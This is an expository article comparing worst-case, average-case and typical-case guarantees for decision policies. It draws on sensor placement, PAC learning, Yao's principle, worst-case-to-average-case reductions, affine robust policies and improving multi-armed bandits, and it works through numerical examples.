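# Typical-case and worst-case guarantees for learned policies

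## Policies, realisations and three kinds of guarantee

A policy is a rule that maps what someone has observed so far to the next action. A hospital protocol that picks the next blood test from the results of earlier ones is a policy, and so is a program that steers a drone from its depth readings. People adopt a policy before they know how the facts will turn out, so anyone who claims it is good has to specify for which outcomes. Researchers in optimisation, statistics and machine learning use three standards for this, which can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. A worst-case guarantee bounds the loss for every possible outcome. An average-case guarantee bounds the mean loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A typical-case guarantee bounds the loss for all outcomes except a set of small probability, and places no limit on the loss within that set.

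### A sensor-placement problem

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define the basic terms with the example of a planner who places sensors one at a time to monitor an area. A sensor may fail, and the planner learns whether each one works before choosing the next location. Each location has an initially unknown state, which is whether a sensor placed there will work. A realisation φ assigns a state to every location. A partial realisation records the states of the locations used so far, and a policy π maps each partial realisation to the next location. One can draw the policy as a decision tree that branches on whether the latest sensor worked, so that each realisation determines one path from the root to a leaf. Golovin and Krause also assume a prior, a probability distribution over realisations that the planner fixes before seeing any data. In the simplest prior, each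 sensor fails independently with a known probability.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how adaptation can increase expected coverage. A planner has two sensors and three possible locations. Location 1 covers 10 hectares of a valley, location 2 covers 9 of those 10, and location 3 covers 6 hectares elsewhere. A sensor fails with probability 0.1 at each location. An adaptive policy places the first sensor at location 1. If it works, the second goes to location 3 and can add 6 hectares; if it fails, the second goes to location 2 and can recover 9. Expected coverage is 14.67 hectares, compared with 14.4 if the planner commits to locations 1 and 3 before seeing whether the first sensor works.

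The loss of a policy on a realisation is a number for how badly it does there, in this case the area left unmonitored. Loss alone can be a poor basis for comparison. If all three locations fail, every policy leaves all 16 hectares unmonitored, and so every policy has the same worst-case loss. Regret removes the part of the loss that no choice could have avoided:

regret(π, φ) = loss(π, φ) − the smallest loss on φ of any policy in the comparison

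Suppose we compare each policy with all fixed pairs of locations. The adaptive policy has regret 6 when location 1 fails and location 3 works, which happens with probability 0.09, and regret 0 otherwise. The fixed plan has regret 9 when location 1 fails and location 2 works, also with probability 0.09, and regret 0 otherwise. The adaptive policy therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, even though both policies could end with nothing covered.

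A regret figure should be quoted with its benchmark, because authors choose different ones. In the sensor case the benchmark is the best pair in hindsight. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy over repeated episodes of a task. Its benchmark is the expected reward of the best policy, which does not depend on hindsight. Regret is the gap between that and the expected reward of the policy in use, summed over the episodes. It therefore counts a bad choice of policy but not bad luck within an episode.

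A policy is near-optimal if its regret is below a stated small bound, or if its value is within a stated factor of the best. Golovin and Krause's theorems on greedy policies, which always take the action with the largest expected immediate gain, use the second definition.

### The guarantees as formulas

Write L(π, φ) for the loss or regret of policy π on realisation φ, Φ for a realisation drawn at random, and b for the promised bound. The three guarantees are:

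- Worst case: max over φ of L(π, φ) ≤ b
- Average case: E[L(π, Φ)] ≤ b
- Typical case: Pr[L(π, Φ) ≤ b] ≥ 1 − δ

The failure probability is δ, and the realisations that the typical-case bound does not cover are called atypical. For the adaptive sensor policy, worst-case regret is 6 and average regret is 0.54. Regret is positive only 9% of the time, so typical-case regret is 0 at δ = 0.1 but 6 at δ = 0.05.

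Only the average and typical cases need a full set of probabilities. *Robust Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (Tang, 2021) defines the worst-case utility of an adaptive policy as the minimum over all realisations with positive probability, so the prior matters only in determining which realisations are possible. Doubling the chance that a sensor fails would change the average and typical figures but not the worst-case one.

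A single problem can also combine the standards. In one of Golovin and Krause's problems, the planner must meet a fixed coverage quota on every realisation, a worst-case requirement, while using as few sensors as possible on average.

The smallest b that satisfies the typical-case formula is a quantile of the loss, known in finance as value at risk. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) use it for predictors that will meet new conditions, such as a medical-imaging model that moves to a new hospital. They minimise the loss level that the predictor stays under with probability α, where α corresponds to 1 − δ. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, apart from conditions of probability zero. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, which need not equal the average. The typical case need not lie between the average and the worst case, because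 with a long enough tail (large losses of small probability) the average can exceed even the 95% quantile.

A quantile depends on how much probability lies beyond it, not on how far out that probability lies. If a policy satisfies a typical-case guarantee, it would still satisfy it if its losses on the atypical realisations were a million times larger. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this explicit in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They train image classifiers to withstand most small perturbations of an image, instead of training against the worst one as is usual, and their bound can ignore perturbations with a large loss as long as these have probability below a tolerance ρ. They call this standard "probabilistic robustness", a term also used in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). They argue for it on the premise that a few rare events cause a disproportionate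 share of the lost performance and extra complexity of worst-case solutions. This premise gives reason to think that covering the rare events reduces performance and adds complexity, but it is not evidence that those events do little harm when they occur.

Dann and colleagues prove that, for any high-probability bound on regret, some algorithm meets the bound on some learning problem while its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This is the fastest growth possible when regret per episode is bounded. It can happen when an algorithm learns well with probability 1 − δ but settles permanently on a bad policy with probability δ.

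### Two policies, three rankings

Suppose policy A has regret 0 on a set of realisations with probability 99% and regret H on the rest, while policy B has regret 1 on every realisation.

| | Policy A, H = 50 | Policy A, H = 500 | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Typical-case regret at δ = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 50 | 500 | 1 |

With H = 50, A is better on average and in the typical case, and B is better in the worst case. The average ranking reverses once H exceeds 100. At H = 500, for example, A averages 5 and B averages 1, so B is better on average. The typical-case ranking stays the same however large H is, because at δ = 0.05 the bad 1% fits inside the uncovered set.

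Changing δ does affect the typical-case comparison. If δ is below 0.01, the bad realisations no longer fit within the allowed failure probability, so A's typical-case regret becomes H and B does better even if H is only 2. A typical-case comparison is thus very sensitive to whether the bad event's probability is slightly below or above δ, but not to the event's size. The average depends on the product of probability and size. The worst case depends only on size, so B would keep its worst-case advantage even if A's bad realisations had a probability of one in a billion, though many people would then think B the wrong choice. Tang notes that a policy with a good average may do very poorly on its worst realisation, and that a guarantee for the worst realisation often lowers the average.

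### Where the randomness enters

So far a realisation has been a single draw, but in most applications chance enters at several points. It affects the problem instance (such as the hospital, terrain or disease), the data used to learn the policy, and later events, such as which patients arrive after the policy is in place. Some policies also involve random choices. A phrase such as "with probability 0.95" has little meaning until one knows which of these sources of chance it refers to.

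It matters a great deal which layer the failures fall in. Suppose two diagnostic models are used across many hospitals of equal size. The first misreads 5% of the images at every hospital, while the second misreads every image at 5% of hospitals and none at the rest. Both have an overall error rate of 5%. Eastwood and colleagues average the error over images within each hospital and then take the α-quantile over hospitals. By this measure, at α = 0.95 the first model has an error rate of 5% and the second has 0. At α = 0.99 the first still has 5%, but the second has 100%.

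The policy's own coin flips are a special case of randomness, because the person who runs the policy controls them. Suppose a planner has one sensor and two sites, exactly one of which is dead. If the planner always picks the same site, the sensor covers nothing in the worst realisation, where that site is dead. Picking by a fair coin toss covers half a site in expectation whichever site is dead, so the guarantee is worst-case over the sites and average-case over the coin. The guarantee holds only if the state of the sites does not depend on how the coin lands.

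*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) keeps these layers separate for robots. It assumes that environments come from some distribution, which need not be known, and draws a set of training environments from it. It uses these to learn a probability distribution over control policies, from which the robot draws its policy. With high probability over the training set, the method bounds the expected cost over new environments and policy draws. With 1,000 training environments, it guarantees a simulated ground robot an expected collision-free rate of at least 87.9%. This guarantee is typical-case over training sets and average-case over new environments and policy draws, so the robot could still fail every time in some environments. For a small drone the guaranteed rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee but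 tests it only weakly, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard example of a guarantee whose strictness changes from layer to layer. It goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, in which Valiant (1984) asked when a program can learn to recognise a concept from examples. The examples come from a probability distribution, and the learner may assume nothing about it. Valiant required that, for every concept in the class and every distribution, the learner should with high probability arrive at a rule that errs on only a small share of cases. He used one parameter for both the probability of failure and the share of errors, and remarked that two would be more precise. The modern definition, as in the lecture notes of Sutherland (2025), uses two parameters, δ and ε. With probability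 above 1 − δ, over the sample and any randomness in the algorithm, the learned rule's error must be at most ε above the best error in the class. The required sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. A PAC guarantee is therefore worst-case over distributions, typical-case over samples, and average-case over the later cases to which someone applies the rule.

Valiant's illustration is an urn with a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. He shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough for the types in the sample to account for all but 1% of the urn, with probability above 99%. For ten types, that is 2,921 draws. The guarantee is worst-case because it holds for any proportions. If one of the ten types makes up only one marble in 100,000, a sample of 2,921 will miss it about 97% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because that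 type is far less than 1% of the urn.

When the class contains a perfect rule, one can add the two allowances, so the learned rule errs on the next case with probability at most ε + δ, or 2% if both are 0.01. This bound is correct for a single use, but the two kinds of failure differ over many uses. The ε share allows occasional errors, whereas an unlucky sample, which has probability at most δ, can produce a rule that is wrong nearly every time.

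## When one kind of guarantee implies another

A worst-case guarantee implies the other two. If a policy's regret is at most b on every realisation, then its mean regret is at most b under any prior, and its regret exceeds b with probability zero. Every conversion in the other direction needs an extra premise or gives a looser bound.

### Between the average and the typical case

Markov's inequality turns an average-case bound into a typical-case one. Suppose the loss is never negative and reaches some level a or more with probability q. Those realisations alone contribute at least a × q to the mean, so q cannot exceed the mean divided by a:

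Pr[L(π, Φ) ≥ a] ≤ E[L(π, Φ)] / a

A policy with mean regret 0.01 therefore has regret of 0.1 or more with probability at most 0.1, and regret of 1 or more with probability at most 0.01. In general, a mean of ε keeps regret below ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so cutting the failure probability tenfold raises the regret bound tenfold. The inequality is exact for some policies. The adaptive sensor policy had average regret 0.54, so the probability that its regret is 6 or more is at most 0.54/6 = 0.09, and its regret is that high exactly 9% of the time.

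Markov's inequality uses the mean loss to bound the probability of a large loss, but it requires the loss to be non-negative. Regret against the best choice in hindsight is always non-negative, but the shortfall from the best policy's expected reward can be negative, because a policy's realised reward can exceed that benchmark by luck. For example, a policy that beats the benchmark by 1 on 99% of realisations and falls 99 short on the rest has a mean shortfall of zero, despite the large shortfall on 1% of realisations.

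The conversion from typical to average needs a cap M on the loss. Realisations that the guarantee covers contribute at most ε to the mean, and the atypical ones at most δM:

E[L(π, Φ)] ≤ ε + δM

With ε = δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the mean is at most 0.02. With M = 1,000 the bound rises to 10.01, and without a cap the mean could be infinite. A bound on the mean squared loss, E[L²], can replace the cap, because the atypical realisations contribute at most √(δ × E[L²]) to the mean. This helps when losses have no natural maximum, though some bandit algorithms have regret so heavy-tailed that this term is large too.

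### From the average to the worst case

A realisation with probability p and loss L adds p × L to the mean. If the rarest possible realisation has probability p_min, then

max over φ of L(π, φ) ≤ E[L(π, Φ)] / p_min

This bound is very weak in most problems. Twenty independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely settings, so a mean regret of 0.01 is compatible with a regret of about 10,486 on one of them. In the sensor problem, the rarest realisation is that all three locations fail, which has probability 0.001. This gives a bound of 540 on worst-case regret, while the actual worst-case regret is 6. If the unknowns are continuous, single realisations usually have probability zero, in which case there is no bound.

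A typical-case guarantee becomes a worst-case one when δ is below p_min, because the uncovered set is then too small to contain even one realisation. For the switches, δ would have to be less than about one in a million.

### Yao's principle

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, relates average-case performance to worst-case performance without dividing by p_min. It concerns the best performance any policy can achieve rather than the performance of a given policy.

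Suppose a technician must find the one faulty valve among 100 and opens them one at a time until she finds it. Her loss is the number of valves she opens. Any fixed order has a worst case of 100, because the fault may be in the last valve. If she shuffles the order at random, she opens 50.5 valves in expectation wherever the fault is. No randomised policy has a lower worst-case expected loss. If the fault is equally likely to be in any valve, every fixed order takes (1 + 2 + … + 100)/100 = 50.5 openings on average. A randomised policy chooses among fixed orders at random, so it also averages at least 50.5. Its expected loss at the worst fault position is at least as high as this average, so it is also at least 50.5.

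The same steps work for any randomised policy R, any prior D and any loss. R's expected loss on its worst realisation is at least its average under D, which is at least the average of the best deterministic policy under D. If there are finitely many policies and realisations, von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games shows that the best R and the hardest D close the gap:

min over R of max over φ of E[L(R, φ)] = max over D of min over π of E[L(π, Φ)], with Φ drawn from D

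The left side is the best worst-case expected performance of any randomised policy, with the expectation taken over the policy's own random choices. The right side is the best average performance of any deterministic policy under the hardest prior.

A good average under one fixed prior is therefore weaker than a worst-case bound, which limits the average under every prior. Suppose the prior puts the fault in valve 1 with probability 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly. A technician who starts with valve 1 then averages only 1.5 openings because the prior is easy, although no policy has a worst case below 50.5. Even under the hardest prior, where the best average equals the best worst case, a policy that achieves the first may not achieve the second. Under the uniform prior, which is the hardest here, every fixed order achieves the optimal average of 50.5 but has a worst case of 100.

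The principle also applies to failure probabilities if the loss is 1 when the policy exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 90 openings, the shuffle fails 10% of the time wherever the fault is, and no policy can guarantee a lower rate. In other problems, the hardest prior may change with the limit.

### Random self-reducibility

For some computational problems, one can turn a program that works on only a fraction α of inputs into one that works on all of them. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) describes such a conversion as raising the success rate from α to 1 without significant extra work. A problem is random self-reducible if one can solve any instance by solving random instances of the same problem.

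The discrete logarithm is a simple example of a problem where a weak typical-case guarantee implies a worst-case one. Let g be a number whose powers, modulo a fixed prime, run through all the non-zero remainders. Given h = gˣ, the task is to find x. Suppose a program solves 1% of all inputs h and fails on the rest. To solve a particular h, we pick a random exponent r and run the program on h × gʳ = gˣ⁺ʳ. This new input is uniformly distributed whatever h is, so the program solves it with probability 1%. Subtracting r from the program's answer gives a candidate for x, which we can check by raising g to that power. After 459 attempts, each with a new random r, the chance of still having no answer is below 1% for every h.

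The formal definition in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) is similarly lenient. It requires the original solver to succeed only on a share of inputs that stays non-negligible as input size grows. The new solver must succeed on every input with probability at least 2/3 over its own random choices. Running it repeatedly brings this probability close to 1, because the definition is for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

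Some problems have no easy check but have algebraic structure instead. The permanent of an n × n matrix A is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, so it is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. Over a large enough finite field, a program that is correct on most matrices can be used to compute the permanent of any matrix A. The method is to draw a uniformly random matrix B and run the program on A + tB for n + 1 different non-zero values of t. Each of these matrices is uniformly random, and the permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. The n + 1 answers, if correct, determine this polynomial, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A. For n = 10 this takes 11 queries. If the program is wrong on at most one matrix in 44, all 11 answers are correct with probability at least 3/4, and a majority vote over repeated runs makes the chance of error as small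 as desired. According to *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019), several other reductions use the same property of low-degree polynomials.

In both examples, one can convert any instance into random instances whose distribution does not depend on the original, then recover the original answer from the answers to those instances. The randomness is essential. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) point out in *Average-Case Complexity* that a deterministic reduction could work only for a problem that is already easy. It would always send the same few queries for a given input, and a solver that is right on most inputs might be wrong on exactly those queries.

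The RSA problem and certain lattice problems have worst-case to average-case reductions. Cryptographers value these reductions because they show that a randomly generated instance is essentially as hard as the hardest one. NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, probably lack random self-reductions. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) cites Feigenbaum and Fortnow's proof that such a reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes, to its third level. Complexity theorists consider this collapse unlikely.

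Policies that act in the world can rarely use this method. A planner with one valley to monitor cannot swap it for a random valley, place sensors there and translate the placement back to the original. For such problems, converting a typical-case guarantee into a worst-case one has to rely on the structure of the loss.

### Adaptive submodularity and the greedy policy

Golovin and Krause found a structure of this kind in diminishing returns. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain in value from choosing item e after observing the partial realisation ψ. They call a value function adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative, and adaptive submodular if further observations never increase it:

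Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and e is not yet chosen

In the valley example, a sensor at location 2 has an expected gain of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 hectares at the start. This gain falls to zero if the sensor at location 1 works and stays at 8.1 if that sensor fails.

Adaptive submodularity depends on the prior as well as on the value function. Suppose all the sensors come from one batch, and either all work or all fail, with equal probability. Each sensor's expected gain is initially half the area it could cover. Once the planner has seen one sensor work, the expected gain of a sensor elsewhere rises to its full area, so the function is not adaptive submodular under this prior.

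At each step, the greedy policy picks the item with the largest Δ(e | ψ). In the valley, this gives the adaptive policy from the earlier example. Golovin and Krause prove that if the value function is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, the greedy policy with k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the expected value of the best k-item policy.

To see why, suppose the greedy policy has picked some items and its expected value is still g below that of the best policy. Running the best policy from scratch at this point would close the gap, because extra items never lower the expected value. That policy uses at most k items, and by adaptive submodularity none of them gains more on average than the best item now available. The next greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap in expectation. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which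 is less than 1/e. With 2k picks the guarantee rises to 86% of the best k-item value, and with 3k to 95%.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP. The guarantee weakens gradually if the planner's prior is slightly wrong. For instance, it falls to 47% if every probability in the prior is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the true one. In both cases, the guarantee applies only to expected value.

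### The worst-case cost of a quota

In the covering problem, where the policy must meet a quota on every realisation at the lowest average cost, it may stop only when its observations prove that it has met the quota. Golovin and Krause also bound the worst-case cost, which is the largest number of items the policy picks on any realisation. Let Q be the expected value of choosing everything, and η the smallest possible non-zero shortfall from full value. For adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular functions,

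worst-case cost of greedy ≤ worst-case cost of the best policy × (ln(Q / (p_min η)) + 1)

The factor 1/p_min appears again in this bound, but inside a logarithm. The bound follows from the argument for the 63% theorem. Suppose the best policy never needs more than k items. After ℓ greedy picks, the expected shortfall is less than Q × e^(−ℓ/k), so about k × ln(Q / (p_min η)) picks bring it below p_min × η. Any realisation still short of the quota would contribute at least p_min × η to the expected shortfall, so every realisation must have reached the quota. Dividing by p_min, as before, adds only a logarithmic number of picks because the expected shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of picks.

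Suppose a doctor must find out which of 1,000 equally likely diseases a patient has, using tests whose result for each disease is known. The value is the number of diseases ruled out, so Q = 999, η = 1 and p_min = 0.001. The greedy policy then needs at most 14.8 times as many tests in the worst case as the best policy. With 20 items, each independently in one of two equally likely states, and a quota of 100, the factor is 19.5. If the best policy needs two or more items, this bound is useless because it exceeds 20, the most any policy can pick. The theorem is informative only when the possible realisations are few compared with all combinations of states.

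Golovin and Krause find it perhaps surprising that a policy built on a prior does well even when an adversary picks the realisation. They suggest that a planner without a strong prior should use one that is as uniform as adaptive submodularity permits, which makes p_min as large as possible. The planner can use this prior to choose items without believing it.

### Corrections to the average-cost bound

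The average-cost theorem, by contrast, had to be weakened. Golovin and Krause first claimed that the greedy policy's average cost is at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times the lowest possible, for problems in which reaching the quota is immediately evident. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof, and in a 2017 revision Golovin and Krause squared the factor and strengthened the assumptions.

*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) removes the square, but its bound grows with the number of items, n. The proof derives the average-cost bound from a typical-case guarantee. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the greedy policy meets the quota within ℓ picks, where ℓ is roughly the best average cost times ln(nQ/η). Otherwise it picks at most n items. Its average cost is therefore at most ℓ + (1/n) × n = ℓ + 1, which is the formula ε + δM with ε = ℓ, δ = 1/n and M =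 n.

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, then proved a factor of 4(ln(Q/η) + 1), which does not depend on n, for a slightly narrower class of value functions that still includes most applications. They also bound the higher moments of the cost, which are more sensitive to the tail. For example, a policy that costs 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance of costing a million has a mean cost of about 2, far below that of a policy that always costs 100. But its mean-square cost is about a million, against 10,000 for the other policy. The same greedy policy has a mean-square cost within a factor of 27(ln(Q/η) + 1)² of the best possible. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared cost then gives a tail bound that falls as the inverse square of the cost.

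Two years later, Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that the squared bound is false too. Their counterexample has four hidden bits, each 0 with probability p, and the aim is to obtain one positive test. Test a is positive if bit 1 or bit 2 is 1, test b if bit 3 or bit 4 is, and test c if bit 1 or bit 3 is. Test d is always positive but costs 1/(1 − p), while the others cost 1. Tests a, b and c look equally good at first, so the greedy policy may start with c, and a small change in the costs forces it to. But c shares a bit with both a and b, so a negative result makes both less promising. The best order is a, b, d. Here Q = η = 1, so the squared factor is 1 and the bound implies that the greedy policy is optimal. Yet at p = 0.7221 the greedy order c, a, b, d costs 15% more on average than the best order, and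 a computer search found a case where the excess is 30%.

The example refutes the theorem for unequal costs, because d has a different cost. It does not contradict the equal-cost version, but Golovin and Krause derive that version from the refuted theorem, so their proof of it no longer holds. The worst-case bound is unaffected because it depends only on the argument behind the 63% theorem.

### Worst-case submodularity

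A planner who cares only about the worst case can also use worst-case gains instead of expected gains in the greedy rule. Tang defines the worst-case gain of an item as its smallest gain over all states still possible, and calls a value function worst-case submodular if further observations never increase this gain. If the gain is also never negative, and the value of a set of items depends only on their own states, picking the item with the largest worst-case gain at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best worst-case value. The guarantee is trivial when the sensors can all fail outright, because then even the best policy has a worst-case value of zero. It is more useful when a faulty sensor only loses some of its range.

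Diminishing returns on each separate realisation are not enough for this theorem, contrary to an earlier claim by Cuong and colleagues. In Tang's counterexample, one item always adds a tiny value ε. Two others each add either 1 or nothing, but at most one of them adds nothing. A planner with two picks should take both of these, which guarantees a value of at least 1. The worst-case greedy policy instead starts with the tiny item, because only that item has a guaranteed gain. Its second pick may then add nothing, leaving a total of ε.

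For the covering problem, *Worst-Case Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Yuan and Tang, 2022) uses the corresponding rule, which picks the item with the largest worst-case gain per unit of cost. Its worst-case cost is within a factor ln(Q/η) + 1 of the best. This factor does not depend on p_min, and the rule needs to know only which realisations are possible, not how probable they are. Golovin and Krause had left open whether any efficient policy achieves this factor under their assumptions. Yuan and Tang's theorem settles the question only for worst-case submodular functions, but these include the diagnosis problem.

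| Cost bounded | Result | Factor | Diagnosis with 1,000 diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Golovin and Krause, revised (refuted for unequal costs) | (ln(Q/η) + 1)² | 62.5 |
| Average | Al-Thani and colleagues | 4(ln(Q/η) + 1) | 31.6 |
| Worst case | Golovin and Krause | ln(Q/(p_min η)) + 1 | 14.8 |
| Worst case | Yuan and Tang | ln(Q/η) + 1 | 7.9 |

Each factor compares a policy with the best policy under the same standard, either worst-case or average, so the smaller worst-case factors do not mean that policies do better in the worst case than on average.

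If a value function is both adaptive submodular and worst-case submodular, a planner can get both a typical-case and a worst-case guarantee by splitting its picks between two rules. Tang's hybrid policy makes the first half of its picks with the worst-case greedy rule and the second half with the ordinary greedy rule, ignoring what it observed in the first half. The first half alone secures close to 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the best worst-case value, and the second half alone secures close to the same fraction of the best expected value. The other picks cannot reduce either amount.

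## What it costs to be near-optimal on every realisation

Adding a worst-case guarantee to Tang's hybrid policy lowers the share of the best expected value that the policy secures from 63% to about 39%. Losses like this are the main argument for the typical-case standard. A policy that must perform well on every realisation may have to give up much of its value on the realisations that actually occur. A worst-case bound can also mislead someone choosing between policies, because it describes each policy on its own worst instance, which may never occur.

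### Affine policies

Suppose a company sets its production before it sees demand, and can buy more at a higher price afterwards. In a two-stage robust problem of this kind, a planner chooses first-stage quantities x, then sees the demands h, then chooses second-stage quantities y(h). The demands may lie anywhere in a fixed set U, and the planner minimises the total cost for the worst h in U:

min over x of [ c·x + max over h in U of min over y(h) of d·y(h) ], where Ax + By(h) ≥ h and no quantity is negative

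The problem has m demands and n second-stage quantities. The matrices A and B give how much each unit of x and y, respectively, contributes to each demand. Inventory planning, facility location and network design can all take this form.

The best second-stage rule may be any function of h and is hard to compute or even approximate closely. An affine policy must have the form y(h) = Ph + q. For example, it might buy 20 units plus 0.3 for each unit of demand in the north and 0.8 for each unit in the south. For a large class of problems, linear programming can find the best P and q quickly.

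Bertsimas and Goyal proved that the best affine policy costs at most on the order of √m times as much as the best unrestricted policy, and that this order is tight. With 10,000 demands the factor could be around 100. Yet in experiments affine policies usually come close to the optimum. El Housni and Goyal (2017), in *Beyond Worst-case*, try to explain the difference by drawing the entries of B at random. If the entries are independent draws from one distribution on [0, b] with mean μ, and m and n are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 1/m

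cost of best affine policy ≤ b / (μ(1 − ε)) × cost of best unrestricted policy, where ε = (b/μ)√(ln m / n)

For entries uniform on [0, 1], b/μ is 2, so the factor approaches 2 as the problem grows. At m = n = 10,000 it is 2.13.

The proof uses an equivalent problem whose uncertain quantities are non-negative prices, one for each demand. Affine policies are optimal when the set of possible prices is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. If the set lies between a simplex and a copy κ times as large, the best affine policy costs at most κ times the optimum. After rescaling so that every second-stage unit has the same cost d̄, each of n constraints caps a weighted sum of the prices at d̄, with weights from one column of B. No weight exceeds b, so any prices that add up to at most d̄/b are possible. Averaging the n constraints gives weights close to μ, so no possible prices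 add up to much more than d̄/μ. κ is therefore close to the ratio of these two limits, b/μ.

Only B is random in this result. Both costs in the inequality are for the worst h in U, and when B is favourable the inequality holds for every U at once. The guarantee is therefore typical-case over problem instances and worst-case over demands. On the atypical instances, which have probability at most 1/m, the affine policy still meets every demand in U because its constraints require it to. The only risk is that its cost exceeds the bound.

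The theorem is weak in some settings. If each entry of B is 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, b/μ is 100, which improves on √m only when m is above 10,000. The bound also takes effect slowly. At m = n = 30 with uniform entries it allows a factor of 6.1, which is no better than √30 ≈ 5.5. The experiments went much better than this:

| Demands (m) | Average cost ratio, affine to best | Largest ratio | Time for best policy | Time for affine policy |
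|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 10.6 s | 0.01 s |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 110.6 s | 0.23 s |
| 30 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 761.2 s | 1.29 s |
| 50 | unknown | unknown | over 3 hours for most instances | 14.9 s |

These figures are for uniform entries, with 20 instances of each size. Results were similar for entries distributed as the absolute value of a normal variable. At m = 30, computing the exact optimum took about 590 times as long and would have saved 1% of the cost. The comparison leaves out the first-stage decision, because El Housni and Goyal set A and c to zero to make the optimum computable. None of the 120 instances had a gap above 4%, but that would not be surprising even if 2% of all instances did.

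El Housni and Goyal also construct a distribution on which affine policies do badly. Each second-stage quantity serves its own location with coefficient 1 and every other location with a random coefficient between 0 and 1/√m. The extreme demands in U are one unit at a single location, or 1/√m units at every location but one. Without the constant q, an affine policy's response to one unit at a single location must cost at least 1. The spread-out demand is 1/√m times the sum of m − 1 such demands, and the policy is linear, so its response costs at least (m − 1)/√m. An unrestricted policy can meet the spread-out demand at a cost of about 2, because each unit helps at many locations. With 10,000 locations the two costs are about 100 and 2. Even with a constant q, the best affine policy costs on the order of √m times the optimum with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

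The result is therefore good for one distribution and bad for another, in both cases with probability at least 1 − 1/m. Random noise in the coefficients does not remove the bad cases here, although it can in other problems, which is the idea behind smoothed analysis. El Housni and Goyal conclude that bad instances need a structured distribution and may be hard to generate completely at random. This is reassuring about randomly generated test problems but less so about real ones. The demand set in their example is contrived, but it is not unusual for a depot to serve its own town better than others.

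### Arms that improve with use

For affine policies, a weaker standard mostly saves computing time, but in other problems it allows a higher reward. A bandit policy repeatedly chooses one of k options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. In the improving version, an arm's reward increases with the number of times the policy has pulled it, with diminishing returns. An arm might be a technology that improves with investment, or a setting for a machine-learning model whose accuracy rises with training. The t-th pull of arm i gives reward fᵢ(t), and the policy has T pulls in total. If the reward curves were known in advance, the best plan would be to pull a single arm all T times.

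Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, measures policies against this plan. Comparing only the rewards available at each step would be easier, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose one arm gives a reward of t/T on its t-th pull and another always gives 0.1. A policy that always pulls the second arm never passes up a larger immediate reward, yet it earns a total of 0.1T when it could have earned about 0.5T.

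Small regret against the stricter benchmark is impossible. For example, the rewards of two arms may rise identically until pull T/2, after which one arm goes flat and the other keeps rising. A policy that has been pulling the arm that goes flat has too little time left to gain by switching, and it ends with regret of about T/8. Researchers therefore use the ratio of the benchmark's reward to the policy's. With k arms, deterministic policies can do no better than a factor of order k. For randomised policies, *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) proves that the best possible factor in expectation is of order √k, if the policy is given the highest reward that the best arm will reach. Without that information, the paper's policy loses a further factor of order log k.

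The lower bound uses k arms, one of which, chosen at random, is good. Each arm initially gives a reward of t/T on its t-th pull. After T/√k pulls, the reward stays at 1/√k for every arm except the good one, whose reward keeps rising to 1. The policy can recognise the good arm only by pulling it more than T/√k times, and it has time to do that for at most √k arms, so it finds the good arm with probability at most 1/√k. Otherwise it earns at most 1/√k per pull, while pulling the good arm every time earns at least T/2. Adding the two cases gives an expected reward of at most 3/√k of the best, or 30% with 100 arms and 3% with 10,000. By Yao's principle, every randomised policy does no better than this on some instance.

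The policy that matches this bound picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it while the reward stays on or above a straight line from zero to the highest final reward. When the reward falls below the line, the policy drops the arm for good and picks another. Diminishing returns keep the best arm on or above the line, so the policy never drops it. The policy matches the bound only in order of growth. With 100 arms, the proof guarantees about 1/80 of the best reward, while the upper limit is 30%.

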